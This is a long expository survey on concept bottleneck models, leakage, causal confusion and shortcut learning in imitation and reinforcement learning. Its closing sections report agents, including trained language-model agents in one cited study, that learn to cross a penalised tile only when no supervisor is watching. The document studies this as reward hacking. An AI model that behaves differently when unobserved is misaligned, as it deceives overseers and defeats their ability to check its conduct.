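In a gridworld, a programmer can write a rule that reduces the observation. For a camera image, a network usually has to learn the reduction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design for classifiers. One network, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept values ĉ, such as whether a bone spur is present. Another network, f, turns those values into the output:

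ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Because f receives nothing except ĉ, the input can affect the output only through the concepts. In a policy, the output is an action.

Training requires examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the correct output. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures. Independent training teaches g to predict the true concepts and separately teaches f to predict the output from the true concepts. Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on the predictions that g makes. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise the sum, over all examples, of

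L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the error in the output, L_j is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is very small, the concept values can drift away from their names.

A person can correct the model while it is running. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the image, she can overwrite that value, and f recalculates the patient's arthritis severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays by replacing the model's values for up to ten clinical concepts with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate because its f had learned from true values. A joint model with a small λ became slightly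 less accurate after corrections because its f had learned to use values that did not match the concepts' names.

Corrections are much less dependable if the model also receives the original input. As Koh and colleagues point out, the model may then infer the same concept from that input, so nobody can change the concept in isolation. For example, if a robot's policy receives both a camera image and a distance reading, an operator could correct the reading, but the policy might still act on the distance it inferred from the image. This is a practical reason to replace the observation with safety-relevant variables instead of adding them to it.

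### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

The classic evidence that a bottleneck can help under distribution shift comes from bird photographs. Koh and colleagues used a dataset of 200 species with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own type of background. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a species always shown against the sky in training might appear on grass.

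| Model | Errors on the original photographs | Errors after the backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The middle column comes from models trained on the original photographs. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat in that column but helped when the backgrounds changed. The researchers explain that many species share each attribute, so black wings, for example, appear against many kinds of background during training. This weakens the link between the attribute and any one background.

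The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds. They also got about 7% of the 112 attributes wrong, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. The network g still receives the whole photograph, so a misleading background can distort the concepts it predicts. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

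### Information that leaks through the concepts

A bottleneck restricts f only if the concept values carry no information beyond the concepts, but researchers soon found that they often carry more. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input the concept predictions depended on and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) analysed a related problem with soft scores. A true concept label is 0 or 1, but a network produces values such as 0.03 or 0.08, and the differences between them can carry extra information.

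*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains this with an experiment on handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, but the bottleneck has only two concepts, say "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". For a 7 or an 8, both true labels are 0, so the labels can't distinguish the two. But an 8 looks more like a 3 than a 7 does, so it may score 0.08 for "this is a 3" where a 7 scores 0.01, and f can learn to use this difference.

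Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

so that the learned value Ĉ_i reveals more about the answer Y than the true value C_i does. This matters for robustness because the extra information can include the very background that the bottleneck was meant to exclude. A person who reads only the concept names would not notice.

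Independent training is one remedy, since f learns from labels of 0 or 1 and never from the small differences between soft scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a newer design that also models how concepts depend on one another. One test shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the model, so that the labels no longer revealed anything about the image or the answer. Accuracy above what is possible without that information would indicate leakage. The new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. An earlier "label-free" design leaked strongly because its final layer used information about the answer contained in continuous concept values.

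Some popular designs still leak information beyond the named concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A separate classifier identified birds more accurately from these numbers than from the concept scores that users see, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one.

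A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model relies on its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for the extra information that concepts carry about the task and about one another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed scores of this kind for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 for leakage about the task, while a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information.

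### The enemy paddle in Pong

The bird models classify photographs, whereas a policy's actions affect what it observes next. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built bottleneck agents for nine Atari video games. One layer lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. The next computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a sequence of simple comparisons that a person can follow. The agents received nearly exact object positions read from the game's memory, and performed at least as well as agents that learned from screen images.

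In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent mainly compared the height of its own paddle with that of the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The enemy is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. When Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of a game with a randomly acting player, the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. They suggest that the enemy's paddle was also a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

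They then made the enemy invisible but let it play as before. Both the concept agents and the agents that learned from images fell to the level of random play. An agent that tracked the ball should have coped, because the ball remained visible and moved under the same rules.

The concept agents had the ball's exact position all along. Supplying the right variable was therefore not enough to make them use it. Nor was it enough to restrict them to named concepts, since "enemy paddle" is a perfectly clear name for a concept that was misleading here. (Researchers call reliance on something that merely accompanies the right cue causal confusion.)

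The bottleneck made the fault easier to find and repair. For the image-based agents, Delfosse and colleagues had produced importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were playing sensibly. The decision tree showed the actual comparison. The researchers then removed the enemy from the list of objects, along with irrelevant properties such as colour, and trained new agents. These scored an average of 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unrestricted concept agents and 14.6 for a human player. They could also play when the enemy was invisible.

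Retraining was essential to this repair. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models classifying photographs of land birds and water birds had come to rely on named background concepts. After retraining with bird-related concepts only, the models reliably classified birds on unusual backgrounds. Deleting the background concepts without retraining made the paper's own model 40 percentage points more accurate on land birds photographed at the water, but 23 points less accurate on water birds photographed on land and 53 points less accurate on water birds in their usual surroundings.

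In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues gave a Pong agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and report that it did not rely on the enemy. This suggests that a better objective can sometimes fix the problem without restricting the agent's concepts, although they give no scores for this agent with the enemy hidden. Both fixes require someone to know that the agent should rely on the ball rather than the enemy. Named concepts make that knowledge easy to apply, because a person can delete a concept from the list or use one to define a reward.

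A restriction would not have helped in another game, Kangaroo, where the reward was the problem. The player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The concept agents learned to punch monkeys, much as the image-based agents did, and completed the level only after the researchers added a reward for moving towards the baby.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents without the computed relations. Removing the relations made a significant difference in only one of the nine games for neural-network agents, which could calculate distances from positions themselves, but the decision trees got worse in six. This fits Xu and colleagues' account of usable information, in which the usefulness of a computable variable depends on what the learner can calculate.

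### Learning from imperfect object positions

Most robots cannot read exact positions from a computer's memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues made their system miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of three pixels in each direction to every position. The neural-network version of their agent learned policies about as good as it did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo.

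These agents trained with the noise, so they could adapt to it. The experiment shows that a concept policy can learn from an imperfect detector, but it does not test a policy that trained on exact positions and later receives inaccurate ones. It also does not include the decision-tree agents. Someone who deliberately falsifies a concept would choose more damaging errors than random noise.

### Easier games, worse scores

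Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly tested agents on changes that should leave a game as easy as before or make it easier. They did this because a harder game would lower almost anyone's score, so a drop would not show that the agent had learned the wrong thing. Their software, HackAtari, alters values in a game's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. A variation of Pong keeps the enemy still while the ball is travelling towards the agent.

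To check that people find the changes easy, the researchers recruited about 130 participants online and assigned each to one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the games, and much higher in most of those. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze.

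The main test of the agents covered 17 games and about 30 variations. Every type of agent did worse on the variations than on the original games. The decision-tree concept agents from Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from images, stayed above expert human level on average, but its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people had also played. This comparison gives the bottleneck some support on a much broader set of tasks than Pong.

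Agents that receive objects instead of pixels were hardly affected by new colours. This is partly by design, because repainting a car cannot make its position wrong if positions come from the game's memory, as in the Pong experiment. When Blüml and colleagues changed how a game works, most object-based agents did much worse. The concept agents lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games but failed to adapt to several of the others.

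Even when the concepts are accurate, a bottleneck cannot correct a policy that has learned to respond to them in the wrong way. An agent in Freeway may have the exact position of every car and still wait for a gap in traffic that has stopped. Supporters can reasonably claim that concepts protect a policy against changes in appearance, but the evidence that they protect it against changes in the rules of the environment is weaker.

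The study also does not show that named objects kept the overall drop small. Other agents that received objects had larger drops than the decision-tree agents, which also use relations between objects and simpler decision rules. Blüml and colleagues did not test each of these features separately.

### What a missing concept costs

The most obvious objection to a bottleneck is that the policy cannot recover anything the list of concepts leaves out. If the designer forgets to list the remaining safety budget, the robot at the two crossing paths has to choose its ending without that information.

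Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a theorem about simplified state descriptions to limit this loss. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Suppose that whenever two states have the same concept values, their Q* values differ by at most e for every action. Then, for every starting state s,

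V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)²

where V*(s) is the expected reward of the best unrestricted policy, V_c(s) is that of the best policy based on the concepts, and γ is the discount factor. If e is zero, the concepts lose nothing that matters for reward. They can still omit a great deal, provided that the states they merge have the same action values.

The paper's example has four states in a ring. An agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The designer may give it only one concept, either "the state's number is even" or "the state's number is a multiple of three". The values below assume a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state. These assumptions reproduce the averages that Raman and colleagues report.

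| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "multiple of three" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | about 9.1 |

With the "even" concept, the agent stays in odd-numbered states and moves right from even-numbered ones. Staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting one step away is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. No policy can do better, even with full information.

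With the concept "multiple of three", the agent can recognise state 3 but cannot tell states 1, 2 and 4 apart. Its best policy is to stay in state 3 and move right everywhere else. From state 1, where it should have stayed, it goes through state 2 and earns 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. From state 4, it takes three moves to reach state 3, passing through state 1, and earns 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19.

The example also shows how loose the bound can be. For "even", e is 0 and the bound correctly gives a loss of zero. For "multiple of three", staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2, so e is 1.9. The bound is then 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although no policy in this world can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. Raman and colleagues note that the squared term is standard in this kind of theory and hard to improve. In practice, the bound is useful mainly when e is close to zero.

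The guarantee also holds only in the environment where Q* was calculated. If the reward moved from states 1 and 3 to states 1 and 2, the "even" concept would merge states that require different actions. A list of concepts that is complete during training can therefore become incomplete after a distribution shift.

### Choosing concepts and letting other information through

Raman and colleagues use the theory to choose concepts automatically. Their algorithm starts with a trained policy and a bank of candidate concepts. It estimates action values in the states the policy visits, then selects a fixed number of concepts so that states with very different values get different descriptions. They compared it with random selection and two simple rules on five tasks, using a quarter of the available concepts and six training runs. With perfectly accurate concepts, the algorithm came first in four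 tasks. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 5% in the video game Boxing to 159% in balancing a pole on a cart, and was 44% in a simulated insulin-dosing task. In Pong, it did poorly with accurate concepts but well when a network had to predict them from images.

Selecting concepts well also made human corrections more useful. After the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts, policies with the selected concepts scored 87% higher than the best alternative in a task with a key and a locked door, but only 0.5% higher in Boxing.

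The algorithm only partly answers the objection. It can reduce the risk that a designer overlooks a useful concept in a long list, but it cannot add one that nobody put in the bank. It may also select a misleading concept. The bank for Pong includes the height of the enemy paddle, which during ordinary play separates states almost as well as the height of the ball does, so a rule based on values in the training environment gives no basis for rejecting it.

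Espinosa Zarlenga instead lets some unnamed information through. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model that also received 500 unnamed values from the image identified 73.3%. To keep this model responsive to corrections, its training added a penalty for errors made when all the named concepts had their true values. For each species, about four of the five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the strict bottleneck, so the unnamed values had not displaced the named concepts.

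This improves accuracy, but it reopens a route for shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worry as legitimate, since shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off under distribution shift. If a person corrects every concept in an ordinary bottleneck, f receives the same values whether the photograph is familiar or strange. In a model that also has unnamed values, a strange photograph can still distort those values even after the person corrects every concept. Such a model is close to what supporters of direct access propose, since it receives named variables alongside other information from the input.

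## The objection that extra variables become shortcuts

An agent can always ignore a variable that does not help it, according to the value-of-information argument. But a trained network may still use such a variable, because an input can predict the right action in the training data without being a reason to take it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's recorded actions from camera images. The two networks receive the same images, except that the dashboard is masked for one of them. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives it has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect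 of braking and not its cause. This fault, called causal confusion, also made the Pong agent follow its enemy's paddle.

### Right on 19 frames out of 20

Suppose that in a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row, because of a pedestrian. The brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that copies the light misses the first braking frame, when the light is still off, and brakes for one extra frame at the end. It is right on 19 of the 20 braking frames and on 99.8% of all frames.

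On the road, this policy never brakes. The light is off when the pedestrian appears, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off.

The policy fails because the light now depends on the policy's own actions, whereas in the recording the driver's reaction to the pedestrian turned it on. Taking over from the driver therefore creates a distribution shift, even if the road, weather and traffic are the same as before.

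De Haan and colleagues describe the difference with a notation from causal inference, in which do(X) means that someone sets X from outside. In this recording,

P(brake | light on) = 19/20 = 95%

P(brake | do(light on)) = 20/1,000 = 2%

The first line gives the share of frames with the light on in which the driver was braking. The second gives how often the driver would brake if an engineer kept the light on all the time. The driver reacts to pedestrians and not to the light, so the second line equals the usual rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy can match the driver under every such intervention only if it has identified which variables cause the driver's actions.

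### Better predictions, worse driving

The same researchers tested this experimentally by adding the previous action to the input in five standard tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action in a corner of the screen. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when it played.

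They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It compared two policies with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's recent path.

| Policy | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

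The policy with history predicted recorded driving better but drove only about half as far as the policy without it, so a developer who compared them only on recordings would have chosen the worse driver. The policy with history also did worse on average for interventions and collisions, though the spreads overlap.

Leaving out the previous action does not necessarily remove the shortcut. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave imitators two consecutive observations of a simulated robot's joints, from which the previous action can be inferred. They call the result the copycat problem. In all six tasks, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's next action was from the expert's earlier actions. Some imitators controlling the HalfCheetah robot never started moving.

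Even so, history helped on balance. In five of the six tasks, imitators with two observations scored higher than those with one. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to walk, the average score was 363 with one observation, 592 with two and 2,428 for the expert. The extra observation showed how fast the joints were moving, which the policy needed, but it also revealed the last action.

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the useful part. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction harder. The second network also received the correct next action, so training did not push the policy to discard information that the two actions shared. This raised the Walker2d score to 1,296. The improvement was not yet significant when the policy used images as input.

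These experiments weaken the case for supplying extra variables, but they also weaken the case for withholding them. A policy can learn a shortcut from information it has inferred, so withholding a variable offers limited protection.

### A stopped car stays stopped

Unlike a view of the car's own brake light, speed is information a driver needs to judge when to brake. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, therefore gave their policy the current speed alongside the camera image.

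The policy had difficulty setting off again after it stopped. In recorded driving, a car standing at a red light in one frame is almost always still standing in the next, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. The researchers call this the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they added training data. They trained policies on 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and most of the best results came from 10 hours.

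As a partial remedy, they trained the same network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would depend less on the speed it was given as input. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the share barely changed, from 54% to 56%. Some cars still got stuck.

More recent driving systems also depend heavily on speed. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set the speed supplied to the driving system VAD-tiny to zero, and its average planning error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. Any planner that uses speed properly will misjudge a moving car's path if told that the car is stationary, so this result alone doesn't prove that VAD-tiny uses speed as a shortcut. Clearer evidence comes from an example in which another vehicle cut in and VAD-tiny concentrated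 on its own past path, failing to slow down in time.

Tang and colleagues' training method groups recorded scenes into typical contexts and tries to remove whatever the policy could predict from context alone. With the speed set to zero, their system's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. This increase was smaller in metres than the other system's, but both errors grew about ninefold, so the method reduced the dependence on speed without removing it.

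### Does more data help?

Guo, Dong and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" in their robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026). They point out that each form of it has needed its own fix, unless the designer takes the laborious option of repeatedly asking an expert what to do. They also prove that in one setting the shortcut remains no matter how much data the designer collects.

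In their setting, a large pretrained model proposes a robot's movement and a small network adds a correction. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over. If b is the model's proposal and h is the operator's movement, the small network learns to predict

h − b

Suppose the large model proposes a movement b of 5 millimetres and the operator's movement h is 7 millimetres. The small network should learn the correction, h − b, which is 2 millimetres. If the network receives b as an input, it can produce the "− b" part by copying that input with the sign reversed, which leaves it to learn h, the operator's whole movement. The proposal then cancels out when the robot adds the correction to it, so the result makes no use of the large model's skill. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction with b as an input is equivalent to learning the operator's action from scratch.

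In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received b lowered the success rate to 40%. Adding one that instead received only the size of the proposed movement, along with the images and the robot's state, raised it to 95%.

The theorem holds for a training set of any size, but only when the extra input is part of the quantity that the network has to predict. A distance to water or a remaining safety budget is not normally part of that quantity, and Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from the older ones, in which an input merely happens to predict the answer. The theorem also does not show that performance must stay poor, because a large enough network with enough demonstrations could learn the operator's whole movement.

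The evidence on whether more data helps with ordinary variables is mixed. Extra demonstrations helped in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, but extra hours of driving made the inertia problem worse. The brake-light recording suggests why. Copying the light is wrong on 2 frames in 1,000, and a hundred more recordings of similar stops would leave that proportion unchanged. A larger dataset helps reliably only if it puts more weight on the cases where the shortcut fails. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) examines whether sampling such cases more often during training has this effect, and suggests that learners could get more out of many existing datasets.

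### An agent that ignored its own penalties

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, even though it gives the learner feedback on what its own actions lead to, which imitation does not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case.

The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it received its past reward as an input. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner and to remember the route if the partner disappeared.

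The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have detected the problem from its past reward, which was accurate and available throughout.

Here the agent used its partner as a shortcut, not the safety-relevant variable. It failed to use that variable, which could have shown that the shortcut was failing. Following the partner had always worked in training, so the agent had little reason to learn what to do when following led to penalties. An additional training objective, which rewarded accurate predictions of the partner's position, may also have made the partner easier to rely on. An agent could similarly fail to use information about its remaining safety budget if it rarely comes close to exhausting that budget during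 training.

A simpler experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how training can correct this. An agent in a gridworld collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though they could see the whole grid. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the grid without monsters, and they switched to apples. Both groups had the same inputs, but only the longer episodes gave agents a reason to use the information about monsters. The proposed fix for the agent with the misleading partner is similarly to train it with a wider range of partners.

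### Colour, shape and chance

In a different experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem, following colour rather than shape. One possible explanation is that it receives colour directly but has to work out shape from many pixels. If this were generally true, a policy would tend to favour a safety variable it was given directly over any feature it had to infer, even when the inferred feature was the better guide.

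Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that the explanation was incomplete. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. A computer image represents yellow as red plus green, and the agent receives the two as separate channels. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and which one it learned to use was arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes, ended up with different preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

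This is only limited evidence that agents favour whatever is directly visible. It is stronger evidence that training may not determine which of two equally good signals a policy uses. If a distance reading and the colour of the ground predict danger equally well in training, one run may produce a policy that relies on distance and another may produce one that relies on colour, with the same training score. A designer who supplies a safety variable therefore has to test several trained policies in situations where the two signals disagree.

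### Learning from consequences

One way to address the objection is to train the policy on the results of its own actions. In a simulator, a car that brakes only when its brake light is already on hits the pedestrian and loses reward. De Haan and colleagues found some support for this approach with GAIL, a method that compares an imitator's behaviour in the environment with the expert's. On the hopping robot, adding the previous action did not significantly change how well GAIL learned. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, and in the Atari games it never did better than chance.

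An agent that acts can learn what its actions cause, but it may still misjudge which features of the situation matter, as *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. If the items people click on during training always have sensational headlines, a recommendation system may learn to choose items by their headlines. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (2021) shows that causal confusion can arise in agents that learn by acting, and traces it to insufficient exploration.

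This is a problem for safety because the situations that would correct an agent's mistake about what is dangerous are often the ones the designer wants it to avoid. A robot that never goes near the shore has little chance to learn that distance to water matters. Learning from consequences is therefore a good answer when a simulator can easily supply varied accidents, but a poor one when training takes place in the real world.

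### Intervening to find the cause

A designer can also test directly which variables the policy should use. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the car on the hill has 8, but the 30 variables they used in Pong give more than a billion. Instead of trying every subset, they ran policies with some of them in the environment and estimated how much each variable contributed to the score.

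This method identified the true causes within tens of episodes in the hill and hopping tasks. In Pong and UpNDown, the policies did as well as ones that had never received the previous action. Asking the expert to label difficult situations also helped in the two simpler tasks, but not in the games.

The method works best if each input stands for one thing. Mixing the hill task's three variables, so that each input combined all three, lowered the score from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. This favours explicit access, since a separate, named variable is easy to switch off and test.

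One difficulty is that someone has to let faulty policies act or have an expert available to answer questions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) avoids this by using fixed recordings, but it has to assume that hidden disturbances simply add to the expert's actions and become independent after a known number of steps. The other difficulty is that switching a variable on or off cannot repair a policy that needs the variable but uses it wrongly. Without a speed reading, a car might set off more readily at a green light but would be worse at judging when to brake.

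### Choosing causes instead of effects

The simplest reply is to give the policy only variables that causally affect which action is right. This would include distance to water, because moving the water changes what the robot should do, but exclude the brake light, because switching the light on gives the driver no reason to brake.

Whether to include a variable should depend on whether changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change what the agent ought to do. Some variables that result from the agent's earlier behaviour meet this test, so they should not all be excluded. For example, the remaining safety budget depends entirely on past costs, yet it can change which action the agent should take now.

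Learned variables need particular care because they can mistake a policy's caution for a safe state. The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues gives the safest label to every state in an episode without an accident. If earlier policies always slowed down beside a ledge and never fell, the model could learn that the ledge is safe. A new policy that relied on the model might walk past the ledge at full speed. The mix of policies in the model's training data reduces this risk, but a frozen model could not correct the mistake.

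Speed can become a shortcut even though it is a true cause, and so can a robot arm's position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, then changed the table's height. Each entry gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Input to the policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
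|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images and arm position | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The same, with the position shifted to match the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Camera images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images from wider-angle cameras only | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy with the arm's position had memorised movements that suited one table. Removing the position largely solved the problem, but with the table at 90 centimetres, the policy worked reliably only with cameras that showed more of the workspace. Shifting the position to match the new table worked perfectly without removing the variable. The original policy failed because the arm's height was measured from a fixed point, while the task depended on its height above the table. A safety variable measured relative to the hazard, such as distance to water, avoids this particular problem.

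## The objection that agents will game variables about scoring and supervision

A dashboard light misled a driving policy because the light accompanied the right action without being a reason for it. A variable about supervision can cause harm without misleading the agent, because the agent's reward depends on whether anyone is watching, even though its designer wants the same behaviour either way. The variable may stay accurate after training, and the agent may respond to it exactly as its reward encourages.

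### What an agent gains from seeing its supervisor

The Absent Supervisor gridworld of Leike and colleagues is simple enough that we can calculate this effect exactly. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut across a yellow tile takes three steps and earns 47, or 17 if a supervisor is there to impose a 30-point penalty. The safe route takes nine steps and earns 41. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which uses this gridworld to study danger warnings, gives the same figure for the safe route.

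If the supervisor is present with probability p, the shortcut is worth on average

47 − 30p

The shortcut averages less than 41 whenever p is above 1/5. In the gridworld p is 1/2, so the shortcut averages 32, and an agent that cannot see the supervisor does best by taking the safe route every time. An agent that can see the supervisor does best by taking the safe route when the supervisor is there and the shortcut otherwise.

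Leike and colleagues also keep a second score, the performance function, which the agent never receives. It deducts 30 points for crossing the yellow tile in every episode, supervised or not.

| Agent with the best policy for its reward | Average reward | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the supervisor | 41 | 41 |
| Can see the supervisor | 44 | 29 |

As Good's theorem implies, the extra information does not lower the average reward, which rises by 3 points. But performance falls by 12.

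Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The researchers do not consider this a flaw in the algorithms, which worked as designed. They compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

### Language models in the same gridworld

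In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworld into text and gave it to four language models. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but nothing about rewards or the purpose of the task. Each model played 100 episodes.

| Model | Average reward | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 |
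| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |

The four models ignored the supervisor rather than gaming the supervision variable. They had no information that the yellow tile carried a penalty, and Çağatan and Zhao report that they preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. Their rewards are consistent with this, since all four scored below 32. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages at most 32, while one that takes it only when unsupervised can average 44. The gaps between reward and performance, of 13.5 to 17.1 points, are weaker evidence about whether the models exploited the supervisor's absence, because an agent that crosses the tile in every episode also has an expected gap of 15, as half of its crossings go unpunished.

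Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the reward in the gridworld. Before training, these models scored near the bottom and showed no gap between reward and performance. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 but a performance of only about 10. With the 14-billion-parameter model, reward rose to about 40 and performance to about 25.

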